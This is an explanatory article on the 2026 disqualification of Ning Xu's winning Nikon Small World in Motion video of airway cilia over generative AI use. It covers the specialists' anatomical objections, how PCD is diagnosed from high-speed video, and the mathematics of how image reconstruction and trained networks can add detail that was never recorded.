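# The disqualified winner of Nikon's 2026 Small World in Motion competition

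## The competition, the winning video and its disqualification

On 9 October 2026 Nikon Instruments, Nikon's microscope company, withdrew first prize in its Small World in Motion competition from Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The company had ruled that his entry broke the competition's rules on generative AI (software that produces new images, video or text from patterns learned from other data). The prize was for a video, though many reports called the competition a photography contest.

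### Small World in Motion

Nikon runs two competitions that are easy to confuse. Small World, for still photographs taken through a light microscope, began in 1975. Nikon added a category for movies in 2011 and named it Small World in Motion, according to the competition's home page. The category accepts any movie or time-lapse sequence shot through a microscope, so entries can show events too fast or too slow for the eye to see. The 2025 first prize went to a video of a thymeleaf speedwell, a small flower, pollinating itself, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Small World in Motion Winners Reveal Hidden Microscopic Wonders* (2025). The 2026 edition, the sixteenth, drew more than 340 entries from 40 countries, according to *Microscopic Universes Come Alive in Nikon's Small World in Motion Contest* (Andres, 2026), in the art and design magazine Colossal.

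The same panel judges both competitions. For 2026, Nikon appointed four people and scheduled the judging for 2–4 June at a research park in San Diego. Joe Dragavon directs a light-microscopy facility at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Meredith Sagolla runs light and electron microscopy at the biotechnology company Genentech. Corey S. Powell is a science writer who has edited Discover and American Scientist. Quinten Geldhof designs exhibits at the Museum of Science in Boston, makes microscopy videos that have reached millions of viewers, and took fifth place in the 2024 video competition.

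The panel has a good deal of experience with microscopes and pictures, but none of the four biographies mentions airway cilia or lung disease. The closest connection is Sagolla's doctoral research on the internal skeleton of organisms such as *Giardia*, a parasite that swims with flagella, which are closely related to cilia. It would be unfair to make too much of this, because no panel of four could include a specialist for every subject. The honourable mentions listed in Nikon's *2026 Small World in Motion Competition* (2026) range from crystallising salt water to the moving retinas of a crab spider.

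The judges score entries on originality, informational content, technical proficiency and visual impact, according to the competition's main page, Nikon's *Small World in Motion*. Nikon called the second criterion "scientific and informational value" when it announced the 2026 panel. Neither version explicitly includes accuracy, though an inaccurate video would seem to have little or no informational value.

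The panel ranks five winners and can award any number of honourable mentions; in 2026 it awarded 26. Nikon promised winners up to $3,000 and international media recognition. For the 2025 edition, Nikon (2024) listed prizes of $3,000, $2,000, $1,000, $800 and $600 for first to fifth place and $200 for each honourable mention, all paid as gift cards. The publicity is probably worth more to a working scientist than the gift card.

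### Cilia and primary ciliary dyskinesia

Cilia are hair-like structures on the surface of cells. In the airways, they beat in coordinated waves that move mucus out of the lungs, along with the dust and microbes trapped in it. Primary ciliary dyskinesia (PCD) is a rare inherited disease in which the cilia beat abnormally or not at all. Mucus then stays in the airways, and infections keep coming back.

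Healthy cilia beat too quickly to judge by eye. UMass Medical School (2011) described how a group of its researchers filmed cilia through a microscope at 200 frames per second and played the footage back at 10. At that speed, they could clearly see the bending and waving of normal cilia and the faulty movement in a model of PCD, where the cilia produced no fluid flow.

Video of cilia therefore has a medical use. Robert Hirst, lead scientist at the British National Health Service's centre for PCD diagnosis at the University of Leicester, has spent twenty years diagnosing patients by examining the speed and shape of their cilia's stroke, the length of the cilia and the form of the cells that carry them. Nikon emphasised this use when it announced the 2026 winner, writing in the subtitle of its press release that the video showed "the importance of advanced microscopy in diagnosis of diseases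 defined by movement".

### The entry as first published

The winning entry had its own page in the competition's online gallery, Nikon's *Abnormal beating of airway cilia from a child with Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia* (2026), which took its title from the caption. The rest of the caption explained that PCD is a genetic disorder affecting respiratory function. Nikon gave Xu's affiliation as Tsinghua's Department of Precision Instrument, which is an engineering department and not a clinical one. (PetaPixel later described him as a researcher at the National University of Singapore; Nikon and most of the press kept to Tsinghua.)

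The page listed the technique as "Diffractive Super-Resolution Microscopy". Super-resolution methods show detail finer than an ordinary light microscope can. Light spreads as it passes through a lens, which blurs together details less than roughly 200 nanometres apart, about the width of a single cilium. Many super-resolution methods get below that limit by reconstruction. Reconstruction, a legitimate practice, means computing an image from measurements that do not form the finished image by themselves.

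The page also gave the magnification of the objective, the lens nearest the specimen, as 100X. Some coverage shortened this to a video "shot at 100x", but the size of a structure on the screen also depends on the other optics, the camera and any later cropping.

In the video, green cilia wave above purple structures. The colours are not suspicious in themselves, because microscopists routinely add false colour to images after recording them. The gallery page listed a patient's cells, the technique and a lens, but it did not mention AI or any step in which software had drawn part of the picture.

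Nikon's descriptions of the footage already differed slightly. The caption referred to cilia *from* a child, whereas the headline of the press release described the winner capturing their movement *in* a child. The caption was more plausible, because clinicians who film cilia for diagnosis usually brush some cells from the patient's nose and put them under a microscope, and a 100X objective does not fit down a child's airway.

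### From the award to the ruling

Nikon announced the result on 16 September. The same day, CNN distributed Finlay and Reck's *Astonishing footage of abnormal cell movement in lungs wins 2026 Nikon video* (2026), which local American outlets carried on their sites. The agency Talker News followed with *Microscopic masterpieces shine in Nikon Small World contest* (2026) on 18 September, and Colossal published a feature on 22 September. Nikon put Xu on its home page as a "Master of Microscopy". He told the press that people who watch cilia beating understand at once that "something beautiful and important is happening inside us".

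Specialists in airway cilia objected to the video, and Hirst was among the first. He told Khedkar (2026), who wrote *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy* for the magazine The Scientist, that he saw immediately that the cilia looked nothing like a PCD patient's. He also said he "put [his] reputation on the line" by being the first to say publicly, on LinkedIn, that AI had generated the video. The claim to have been first is his own, and Khedkar gives no date for the post. She reports that a number of other researchers followed him in pointing out problems with the scale and the biology.

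Some critics commented beneath Nikon's LinkedIn post congratulating the winner. Edward Phelps, an associate professor at the University of Florida, found "many serious problems", including structures that appear and vanish. Ian Donovan, a student at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas, reported that a Google tool had found a hidden watermark of the kind Google puts into AI-generated images. Another critic, Christophe Leterrier, a neuroscientist at the French National Centre for Scientific Research and Aix-Marseille University, had sat on the Small World jury and won awards in the competition in several years. Two former judges were among those who doubted the clip, according to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title after scientists spot telltale signs* (2026).

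Nikon at first stood by the award. It accepted that Xu had used AI, but as enhancement to make recorded content clearer, "not for image generation from scratch", and on that reading the entry complied with the rules. Xu took the same position. As criticism continued, and while the video still held first place, Nikon changed the caption to call it a "rendition" and said it would review both the video and its AI policy. The new wording was a considerable step back from the original caption, since the competition is for video filmed through a microscope.

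TechRadar's *Nikon says it's 'carefully re-reviewing' prize-winning microscope video amid AI allegations* reported the review on 1 October, as did PetaPixel. Slashdot's *Researcher, Dartmouth Professor and Provost Face Accusations of Secretly Using AI* (2026) reproduced PetaPixel's article at length. In a note added to its LinkedIn post, Nikon said it was re-examining the information from "the initial vetting" along with additional material from Xu. The note did not explain how Nikon had vetted the entry before the award. Nikon described Xu as cooperating and said he had supplied detailed documentation of his microscope, imaging methods and processing.

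Xu had replied to critics on LinkedIn that he used AI only in post-processing, to distinguish and visualise features in greyscale images that the microscope system had already reconstructed. By 1 October PetaPixel could no longer find his messages, and his profile seemed to be gone too.

On 8 October FocalPlane, a microscopy site run by the publisher The Company of Biologists, published a call for signatures to an open letter to Nikon. Pleasantine Mill wrote the call, *Please sign and share* (2026), on behalf of a group that included Hirst, researchers at universities in Britain, Switzerland and the United States, and three organisations concerned with PCD and related diseases: the PCD Foundation, PCD Support UK and the Ciliopathy Alliance. The group said expressly that it was addressing Nikon, not Xu. Its main complaint about the review was that, three weeks after the award, nobody outside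 the review could examine the original recording. The group also wanted the caption corrected in the meantime, so the word "rendition" had evidently not satisfied them.

The group planned to close the list of signatories on 12 October and send the letter the next day. Nikon ruled on 9 October, four days before the letter was due to be sent. The review had been under way for at least a week by then, and Nikon gave no indication of why it finished when it did, so it is unclear whether the planned letter prompted the decision.

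### What Nikon decided

Nikon wrote in its statement of 9 October that it had re-evaluated the video and supporting materials, consulted members of the judging panel, and determined that the video "did not comply with the competition rules regarding generative AI". It based the decision "solely" on eligibility, and asked readers not to take it as a judgement of Xu's "professional reputation, scientific contributions, or intent". It added that the episode had shown a need to revisit the rules and evaluation procedures of both competitions.

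Nikon did not say which part of the video broke the rules or which software was involved. It also did not say whether Xu's greyscale footage showed beating cilia, or whether those cilia came from a child with PCD. A Nikon spokesperson confirmed to The Scientist that the review had involved both the entrant and the judges, but declined to discuss the checks further.

Much of the coverage went beyond Nikon's published decision, which addressed only the rule. bdnews24.com's *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026), which drew on a BBC report, opened by stating that experts had "discovered the entry was created using generative artificial intelligence", and TechSpot made a similar claim. This may well be true of some or all of the video, but it is a conclusion the critics reached from the footage. Hirst has no doubt of it. He called the video "AI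 generated" in his email to The Scientist and "fabricated" in a comment quoted by bdnews24.com.

Xu acknowledged using AI and said he had believed he was working within the rules. He denied that AI had generated the video, the cilia or their motion, according to *因违反生成式AI使用规定* (2026), a digest of the BBC's reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He had not answered The Scientist's request for comment when it published Khedkar's report on the ruling.

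The other winners each moved up one place, and a sea slug that had received an honourable mention entered the top five.

| Entrant and subject | Place on 16 September | Place from 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| Ning Xu, airway cilia | 1st | Disqualified |
| Nguyen Nam Nhat, a roundworm and a single-celled *Dileptus* | 2nd | 1st |
| Benedikt Pleyer, jellyfish larvae in water droplets | 3rd | 2nd |
| Andrew Moore, cell division in neighbouring cells | 4th | 3rd |
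| Patrick Hickey, mitochondria and chloroplasts in leaf cells | 5th | 4th |
| Igor Adameyko, a sea slug on the move | Honourable mention | 5th |

Nguyen, from Chu Se in the Vietnamese province of Gia Lai, filmed the new winning video with differential interference contrast, an optical method that makes transparent specimens appear in relief without dye. The UMass researchers had used the same method to film real cilia. If Nikon kept the 2025 prize scale, the change was worth $1,000 to Nguyen and $400 to Adameyko.

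CNN had helped spread the footage in September. It reported the withdrawal on 12 October, as Pageau (2026) noted in *Nikon disqualifies Small World in Motion Video entry for AI use* on the imaging-industry site The Dead Pixels Society.

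## What specialists saw in the footage

Microscopists were publicly raising concerns about the video by 18 September, two days after the award, according to *Sign the open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* (2026), the form Pleasantine Mill's group used to collect signatures. Xu described the regions beneath the cilia as "rendered" from a greyscale recording, which means that a computer drew their appearance. He denied that AI had made the cilia or their motion. Critics therefore contradict him only if they object to the cilia themselves, rather than to the cell bodies.

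### How real airway cells look

Between 50% and 80% of the cells lining the airways carry cilia, according to *Airway Epithelial Cell Cilia and Obstructive Lung Disease*. The others include goblet cells, which secrete mucus, and basal cells, which replace cells that die. In a normal nasal sample, ciliated cells outnumber goblet cells by about five to one, according to *Ultrastructure for the diagnosis of primary ciliary dyskinesia in South Africa*.

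A ciliated cell is columnar, or taller than it is wide. It is narrow at the base, where the nucleus sits, and broad at the top, where the cilia grow. *Third harmonic generation microscopy reveals structure and mucus dynamics* gives the usual figures of 200 to 300 cilia per cell, each 6–7 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) long and 0.2–0.3 µm wide. From the side, the cilia therefore form a dense fringe, slightly shallower than the nucleus is long.

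### The cell bodies in the video

Mill, Manion, Dixon and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the objections in their *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion*, dated 6 October. Mill is a professor at the University of Edinburgh, and her co-signatories include several people who diagnose PCD or run laboratories that study cilia.

Specialists objected that the cells in the video lack the columnar shape of airway cells. On its own, this is moderate evidence, because rough sampling can damage the cells, and a camera pointed straight down at the airway lining shows only their broad tops. But the video shows cilia waving above the cell bodies, so it is presumably a side view, in which the cells' taper should be visible.

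The proportions are much harder to explain away. Mill and colleagues judged the cilia in the video to be ten times longer than the apparent nuclei. They put real airway cilia at about 6–7 µm and the nucleus at about 8–10 µm, which gives a ratio of about 0.6 to 0.9. The video's ratio of 10 is too high by a factor of roughly 11 to 17.

The cilia and "nuclei" in the footage don't have the proportions found in a human airway. If the cilia are drawn to scale, the nuclei are only 0.6–0.7 µm long, two or three times the width of a single cilium. If the nuclei are the correct size, the cilia are 80–100 µm long, about the thickness of a human hair.

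The "ten times" is the weak point in this calculation, because the signatories did not explain how they measured it and may have judged it by eye. But if they overestimated by a factor of two, the video would still be wrong by a factor of 6 to 8. Using more generous figures for real cilia does not help much either. *The Interplay between Airway Cilia and Coronavirus Infection* gives a range of 5–10 µm, which would make the video wrong by a factor of 8 to 20.

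The measurements in *Down‐expression of Foxj1 on airway epithelium with impaired cilia architecture* do not suggest that disease could have lengthened the cilia tenfold. The paper compared healthy people with patients who had bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways that PCD can also cause. The patients' cilia were typically shorter, at 5.34 µm against 7.34 µm, though a few patients had unusually long cilia.

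The comparison also does not depend on magnification. Zooming in enlarges a cilium and a nucleus equally, so the ratio of their sizes stays the same whatever lens Xu used and however he cropped the footage.

This does depend on the bodies being nuclei. Mill and colleagues called them only "apparent nuclei" and said their colour would lead viewers to see them as nuclei. The bodies have been described as blue or purple, and biologists routinely mark nuclei with DAPI or Hoechst, two dyes that attach to DNA and glow blue. Nikon did not name a stain on the original entry page. Three weeks after the award, the signatories were still asking Nikon to publish what was labelled in the sample and how.

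If the bodies are not nuclei, the 11- to 17-fold error disappears, but the colouring is misleading and it is unclear where the real nuclei are. Either way, the lower part of the picture does not accurately show airway cells.

This is the best-supported objection in the dispute, but it concerns the part of the picture that Xu said was rendered, so it does not show that he invented the cilia. However, the changes beneath the cilia are hard to defend as "enhancement", because a step that only made recorded nuclei clearer would have left them the right size.

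In her call for signatures, Mill also listed the size of the field of view among the things that baffled people who image airway cilia every day. A 100X objective typically shows a circle about 0.2 mm across, with room for a few dozen cells in a row at most, and a camera usually records only part of it. But neither the call nor the letter gives the size that the critics inferred or the number of cells they counted, so an outsider would find this objection difficult to check. A microscopist can also legitimately join neighbouring fields into a wider picture, although this would be awkward with cilia in constant motion.

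The video also had no scale bar until 24 September, when one was added after people complained. A missing scale bar is poor labelling, but it does not prove that AI was used. Adding one could not have settled the matter, because if the blue bodies are nuclei, no single bar can be right for both them and the cilia.

### How specialists diagnose PCD from video

The objections to the cilia rest on a different skill, the reading of high-speed video. PCD clinics have a fairly strict routine for it.

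*Characterization of pathogenic genetic variants in Russian patients with primary ciliary dyskinesia* describes brushing cells from a patient's nose, rinsing the brush in warm saline, spreading the liquid on a slide and adding a coverslip. Jackson and Bottier's *Methods for the assessment of human airway ciliary function* advises waiting until the patient has been free of infection for four to six weeks, since infection can disturb the cilia of people without PCD. British diagnostic centres film the cells within hours, at 37 °C. In several PCD samples, the abnormal movement became less obvious as the cilia cooled, so a clinic filming at a lower temperature could miss the disease.

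The camera should record at least 120 frames per second and ideally 500. Jackson and Bottier gave the example of cilia that beat 20 times a second. The camera captures 25 frames of each beat at 500 frames per second but only six at 120, which is too few to follow the shape of the stroke properly. The specialist then plays the recording back at 30–60 frames per second.

This gives two results, beat frequency and beat pattern. Beat frequency is the recording rate divided by the number of frames in one beat, so a beat that lasts 25 frames at 500 frames per second has a frequency of 20 Hz. The specialist averages the frequency over six to ten areas of the sample. Beat pattern is whether the cilia bend fully, move stiffly, twitch or stay still. *Cilia Dynamics in Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia* (Rosario-Ortiz, Muñiz-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) classes frequency as an objective measure and pattern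 as a subjective one. Reading the pattern takes training, and specialists do not yet have a common vocabulary for describing it.

Healthy airway cilia typically beat at 10–20 Hz. Cilia in PCD have no single typical beat frequency, as shown by one patient in *Structural and functional characterization of DNAH5 variants in a Portuguese family* and another in *Functional Evaluation and Genetic Landscape of Children and Young Adults*.

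| Sample | Mean beat frequency | Beat pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy reference in the Portuguese study | 12.75 Hz (range 7–19) | Normal |
| PCD patient with variants in the gene *DNAH5* | 0.66 Hz (range 0–5.8) | 62.5% immotile, 37.5% partly immotile |
| PCD patient with variants in the gene *DNAH11* | 10.77 Hz | 50% static, 46% normal, 4% stiff |

The *DNAH5* patient's cilia hardly moved. The *DNAH11* patient's average beat frequency would count as healthy by the Portuguese reference, although half of the cilia were static. This comparison is rough because each laboratory has to establish its own normal range. Patients with faults in another gene, *HYDIN*, also often have a normal beat frequency, and in those cases only the beat pattern reveals the disease.

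Cilia can also move abnormally but look normal in even a sharp still image. Each cilium contains rows of dynein, a motor protein that makes it bend. Electron microscopy showed structural abnormalities in 97% of the *DNAH5* patient's cilia. But faults in *DNAH11* affect the motor without visibly damaging the structure, so electron microscopy cannot detect them, as Schultz, Elenius and colleagues (2020) explained in *Two novel mutations in the DNAH11 gene in primary ciliary dyskinesia*.

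Video can also mislead, because asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and recent infection can all disturb the beat in people who have not inherited PCD. Clinics therefore sometimes grow the patient's cells in the laboratory and film the new cilia, which should beat normally if the original fault was temporary. Genetic testing identifies up to 70% of cases, so it cannot replace the other tests either. The remaining options are electron microscopy and measuring nitric oxide in the nose. According to *Ciliary Beat Frequency and Pattern*, none of these tests is accurate enough to be definitive alone. *The Diagnosis of Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia* (Harman, Horani and Shoemark, 2026) likewise describes a diagnosis that relies on multiple tests. Mill published the call for signatures on behalf of Horani and others.

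Nobody could therefore have confirmed from the winning clip alone that the child had PCD, and even a normal-looking beat would not have ruled it out.

### The cilia and their movement

Robert Hirst rejected the PCD label because he thought the cilia looked nothing like those of a patient with PCD. He told Khedkar that the claim "needs to be factually correct" and that he was convinced it was not.

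Hirst's judgement is good evidence because a specialist with twenty years of diagnostic experience can quickly recognise when a sample looks wrong. But PCD cilia range from motionless to nearly normal, so it is harder to establish that the footage is unlike PCD than that it is unlike an airway cell. He also could not have measured the beat frequency reliably, because the entry page gave neither the recording rate nor the playback rate. In his brief comments to Khedkar, he did not say which features of the movement were wrong.

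Mill and colleagues said the video misrepresents three things: the movement of cilia in PCD, the appearance of the airway lining, and how sharply today's microscopes can film a beating cilium. They did not elaborate on the first. A single cilium is hard to film sharply because it moves fast and is close to the resolution limit of an ordinary light microscope. CISMM's *the ciliary beat* (2002), a page of genuine footage of human airway cells, shows cilia about 7 µm long that can beat up to 30 times a second. The group had to reduce the noise and raise the contrast to make the motion visible.

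An implausibly clear picture is a reason for suspicion, but a real advance in microscopy could also produce one, and Xu presented his entry as the product of a super-resolution technique. Without the underlying data, clarity is weak evidence for or against the footage's authenticity.

Edward Phelps's objection is more damaging to Xu's account. According to TechSpot, he wrote that some structures "pop in and out of existence" and that cilia "appear from nowhere". Real cilia cannot do this, because a basal body at the foot of each cilium anchors it to the cell, and the cell does not grow and discard cilia between beats.

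A real cilium can seem to vanish in genuine footage. A 100X objective keeps a layer less than a micrometre deep in focus, so a cilium 6 or 7 µm long can easily swing out of that layer and back. But it should blur first and then return to the same root. A slow camera can also make cilia seem to jump from place to place. At 30 frames per second, it would record only one and a half frames for each beat of a cilium beating at 20 Hz. Neither explanation works for the cell bodies, which do not beat.

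If cilia do appear where none had been rooted, at least some of the cilia in the video were not recorded as shown, and Xu's denial cannot be correct as it stands. Of all the biological objections, this one bears most directly on what he disputed. The press quoted it from a short LinkedIn comment, and it would be stronger with a list of frames and positions that others could check.

### Whether the errors point to generative AI

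Mill and colleagues reported that specialists, including former judges of the competition, could not tell whether the footage showed a patient's tissue, cells grown in a laboratory or a single cell copied many times to fill the field. Some of these possibilities involve no AI.

Growing the cells in a laboratory would explain little. In *Characterization of pediatric cystic fibrosis airway epithelial cell cultures*, researchers grew cells brushed from the noses of children with cystic fibrosis, another inherited lung disease. The cultures developed the normal arrangement of ciliated, mucus-secreting and basal cells, and the cilia had their typical internal structure. Nothing in the paper suggests that culture could shrink a nucleus to a tenth of its length. Culture might explain some of the mismatch that Hirst saw, since Hirst and colleagues reported in 2014 that it can alter the characteristics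 of PCD cilia, in a paper that Jackson and Bottier cite.

Mislabelling could also make the movement a poor picture of PCD, but it wouldn't affect the anatomy. Perhaps the cilia came from a healthy person, or someone had slowed them with a drug. Mill and colleagues evidently considered a drug possible, because they asked Nikon to disclose any drug treatment and name the drug used. No one has published evidence that either mistake happened.

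Compositing, or assembling one picture from several, is a more plausible alternative explanation. Placing cilia filmed at one magnification above cell bodies drawn at another would produce this kind of error in the proportions. Copying one cell along a row would produce a suspiciously wide field, and careless joins could make structures flicker. An animator could do all of this by hand with ordinary software.

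Generative AI would explain the same errors with fewer assumptions. A model trained on pictures of cells can produce convincing textures of cilia and nuclei without any measurement of their sizes. Generated video is also known for objects that appear and disappear between frames, because each frame can look plausible without matching the one before. Xu had acknowledged using AI on the footage, which makes it a more likely explanation than hand compositing. The watermark that Ian Donovan reported would be more direct evidence of AI generation, if he was right, but it concerns the image file rather than the biology.

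The experts differed in how strongly they attributed the video to AI. Hirst was certain that AI had generated it. In the call for signatures, Mill wrote that to many in her field the evidence "points strongly" to generative AI, "in whole or in large part". The letter, dated two days earlier, is more cautious. It refers to an "AI-augmented rendering step" and asks Nikon for the recording, but does not state outright that AI generated the video. Melanie White, a cell biologist at the University of Queensland, had criticised the undisclosed use of AI, according to Khedkar. That criticism would apply even if the cilia were real.

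The caution seems right for the biological evidence alone. The proportions are enough to show that the video is not an accurate picture of airway cells. The vanishing structures make generative AI the most likely explanation, but they are not enough to determine how much of the picture it made. The greyscale sequence could narrow that down. If it showed the same cilia, rooted in the same places and making the same strokes, Phelps's objection would be much weaker, and the errors would be confined to the part that Xu said was rendered. If the cilia did not match, his account of their motion would be wrong.

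## Enhancing a recording and generating an image

Xu says the video began as a greyscale recording of real cilia and was processed with AI afterwards. Whether the result is an enhanced recording or a generated image depends on how much of the finished picture the recording determined. The standard mathematical model for that question is more useful here than the label "AI", because harmless and misleading processing can use very similar software.

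### Xu's account of the processing

Xu described the AI step in at least two ways: as distinguishing features in the greyscale images and as rendering the regions beneath the cilia. The *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion*, which links to an interview he gave Nikon, reports that he did the rendering mainly to improve the visual presentation. The letter's sign-up form quotes the phrase "post-processing rendering".

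Distinguishing features is a different process from rendering them. To distinguish features, software marks which pixels belong to a cilium and which to a cell body, so that someone can colour them separately. Microscopists call this segmentation. It leaves the recorded shapes unchanged, whereas rendering replaces the recorded surface with a drawn one. Xu may have used both descriptions for a single step, but segmentation alone would not produce cell bodies with the wrong proportions. In its revised caption, Nikon attributed some structures to "post-processing", which could mean either.

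Xu also named the greyscale sequence from before rendering as the proper reference for the cilia's motion. Offering it was reasonable, but doing so implies that the published video is not the best evidence of how the cilia moved.

He does build microscopes that could plausibly have recorded such a sequence. *Mechanical-scan-free multicolor super-resolution imaging with diffractive spot array illumination* (Xu, Bohndiek and colleagues, 2024) presented a method that lights the specimen with an array of spots. A December 2025 preprint, *Spatiotemporally decoupled super-oscillatory microscopy enables label-free reconstruction of human ciliary waveforms*, is much closer to the subject of the video. A ciliary waveform is the changing shape of a cilium through one beat.

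The preprint lists contributors only by their initials, but "N.X." is almost certainly Ning Xu. S.E.B. and Q.T. match Sarah Bohndiek and Qiaofeng Tan, his co-authors in 2024, and the preprint is dedicated to Tan, who died during the work. N.X. designed the study, built the imaging system, ran the experiments, analysed the data and wrote the manuscript. Two colleagues, B.X. and M.J., provided the cilia.

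This makes it more likely that the video is based on a real recording of human cilia, because Xu had a working system for making one about six months before the judging. It does not show that the winning footage came from that system, and Nikon's original entry page did not mention the preprint.

The preprint's title calls the method "label-free", meaning that it needs no dye. If Xu filmed the winning cells in the same way, the blue of the apparent nuclei did not come from a stain, and Xu or his software must have selected which pixels to colour blue.

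"Super-oscillatory" refers to a way of focusing light more tightly than a lens normally can. A thin plate with a fine pattern (a diffractive element) narrows the centre of the beam but sends much of the light into rings around it. The principle is old. *High-fidelity far-field microscopy at λ/8 resolution* (2022), which shared a Chinese research grant with the preprint, cites a 1952 paper on it by the physicist Toraldo di Francia. The λ in the title is the wavelength of light, and an eighth of the wavelength of green light is about 65 nanometres (nm), roughly a third of the ordinary resolution limit of 200 nm.

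The rings contaminate the image, so a microscope of this kind usually needs further optics or computation to suppress them. This is legitimate reconstruction, but the "greyscale sequence" is probably computed and not what the camera first recorded. Xu's statement that the microscope system had already reconstructed the greyscale images supports this. Anyone comparing the video with that sequence would be checking only the rendering step and would have to trust the reconstruction.

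Nikon may hold much of the missing information in the materials it reviewed, but the public account has gaps at every stage.

| Stage | Public account | Still undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Airway cells from a child with PCD | The supplier of the cells; any dye or drug |
| Recording | 100X objective, diffractive super-resolution | Frame rate, exposure time and length |
| Reconstruction | Greyscale images from the microscope system | Number of exposures behind each image; any use of a trained network |
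| AI step | Rendering of the regions beneath the cilia | The software, its input and instructions; whether it could alter the cilia |
| Finishing | Green cilia above blue or purple bodies | The method of colouring; any copying, joining or retiming |

The most important of these gaps is whether the AI software could alter the cilia. Many image generators that accept a picture as input produce a complete new picture that resembles it, so every pixel is new, even in areas the user wanted to keep. To protect the cilia from such a generator, Xu would have had to mask them or paste the originals back over the output.

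If he did neither, the software could have redrawn the cilia while he believed it had changed only the cells below. His denial could then be honest even though, as Edward Phelps observed, cilia appear from nowhere. This is conjecture, but the name of the software and one intermediate file would probably be enough to test it.

### How a microscope forms an image

The usual model of image formation is a single equation:

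y = Hx + n

Here x is the specimen, a list of the true brightness at every point, and y is the recording, a list of the brightness in each camera pixel. H is the optics, which spread the light from each point over its neighbours, and n is the noise, the random variation that the camera and the light itself add. The microscopist has y, knows H fairly well, and wants to find x.

Suppose two points in a specimen are so close together that the microscope records only their total brightness, which is 10. The true brightnesses could be 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. That means there could be one bright object, on the left or the right, or two dimmer ones. All three would produce the same recording, so no calculation on the recording alone can tell them apart.

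Real optics do the same to all detail below a certain size. The finest repeating pattern that gets through an ordinary microscope has a spacing equal to the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A good 100X oil-immersion objective has a numerical aperture of about 1.4, so the finest spacing with green light at 520 nm is 520 ÷ 2.8, or about 186 nm. This is the source of the familiar 200 nm limit.

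Let z be any pattern made up only of detail finer than this. The optics remove it completely, so Hz = 0. Adding z to the specimen therefore changes nothing:

H(x + z) = Hx + Hz = Hx

Apart from noise, a specimen with a pattern finer than the optical cut-off gives the same recording as a specimen without it. The optics also weaken detail slightly coarser than the cut-off, so noise can hide that detail, which makes the practical limit worse. If 2% of a pattern's contrast reaches the camera and the noise is 5%, the pattern is effectively lost from a single frame.

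True super-resolution overcomes the limit by taking different measurements. In the toy example, the microscopist could light only the left-hand point and take a second reading, which would be 10, 5 or 0 and would resolve the ambiguity. Structured illumination microscopy works on roughly this principle, combining several exposures under different patterns of light.

Super-resolution methods generally take longer to capture an image. According to *Single-frame deep-learning super-resolution microscopy for intracellular dynamics imaging*, basic structured illumination at most doubles resolution, and advanced versions that reach about 60 nm still need several frames per image. Stimulated emission depletion, which scans a very small spot across the specimen, reaches about 50 nm but is too slow for much live-cell work. Methods that locate individual glowing molecules reach about 20 nm but typically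 need thousands of frames.

*Advances in Imaging Techniques for Mammalian/Human Ciliated Cell's Cilia* credits such methods with detailed pictures of how cilia form and move material along their length. A beating cilium is harder to image. If it beats ten times a second, a modest rate for a healthy airway, and its tip travels 10 µm in each beat, the tip moves 0.1 µm every millisecond. Combining nine one-millisecond exposures would smear the tip over 0.9 µm, more than four times the ordinary resolution limit, and a method that needed a thousand such exposures would take ten beats to make one picture.

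Someone who wants a sharp film of beating cilia therefore has a strong reason to get more detail out of fewer frames. A diffractive microscope could help with this, as could software trained on sharp images.

### Where the missing detail comes from

Software that estimates the specimen from the recording usually looks for the image x that makes this total as small as possible:

‖y − Hx‖² + λR(x)

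The first term measures disagreement with the recording. It takes the candidate image, blurs it as the microscope would, subtracts the result from the recording, and adds up the squared differences over all the pixels. R(x) is a penalty, low for images of the expected kind and high for unexpected ones. The number λ sets how heavily expectation counts against evidence. (It has nothing to do with the wavelength, which unhelpfully shares its symbol.)

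In the toy example, all three candidates have a first term of zero because the brightnesses in each add up to 10. The penalty R therefore decides between them, and changing the programmer's assumptions can change the number of objects in the picture even when the recording is the same. If R is the sum of the squared brightnesses, it equals 50 for the image with two points of 5 and 100 for either image with a single bright point, so the software reports two objects. If R is the number of bright points, it equals 2 for the pair and 1 for a single point, so the software reports one object.

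In general, by the equation for z, adding fine detail z to an image doesn't change Hx, so it doesn't change the first term either. Only R can determine whether the output includes z. Any detail in the output that the optics removed must therefore have come from R, however good the software is.

An R that encodes something certain can be very helpful. For instance, brightness cannot be negative, so if the camera in the toy example had read 0 without noise, both points would have to be dark. Microscopists have relied for decades on modest assumptions like this, which add little that a viewer could mistake for anatomy.

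A neural network can include much richer assumptions. A programmer typically trains it on many pairs of poor and good images, adjusting it until its outputs resemble the good ones. Its assumptions come from these images rather than from an R that someone writes down. If the network was trained on images of thousands of airway cells, it can put a convincing cell where the recording contains a grey smear.

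How a programmer scores the network in training affects which errors it makes. Suppose half the training specimens had a single bright point on the left and half had it on the right. A network trained to keep its average squared error low would output a half-bright point on each side, which matches none of the specimens and looks like blur in a photograph. A network trained to make realistic images would output one sharp point, but put it on the wrong side half the time.

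The squared error of the blurred answer is always 25 + 25 = 50. The sharp answer has an error of 0 when it is right and 200 when it is wrong, which averages 100. The sharp image looks better and more realistic, but its average error is twice as large. This is probably the most important thing to understand about AI-processed microscopy, because people naturally take sharpness as a sign that a microscope recorded something clearly.

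The same example suggests why generated structures can flicker. If software chose left or right at random in every frame, the point would switch sides from one frame to the next about half the time. Programs designed for video link the frames to reduce this, with varying success, so faults like Phelps's vanishing structures can remain.

Relying on learned patterns is especially risky when the subject is a disease. A network trained mainly on healthy cilia would tend to make ambiguous cilia look healthy, while one trained on dramatic examples of PCD would tend to exaggerate abnormalities. Either network would perform worst on unusual patients, whose cilia clinicians most need to see accurately. Nobody has shown that Xu's software was trained on cilia at all. If it was a general-purpose image generator, the airway cells in its training data may have been largely textbook drawings and stock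 illustrations.

### Comparing the output with the recording

A useful check on any processed image is to blur it again with H and compare the result with y. If the image is right, the differences should look like noise, with no trace of the specimen's outline. Differences with a clear shape mean that the image is inconsistent with the recording.

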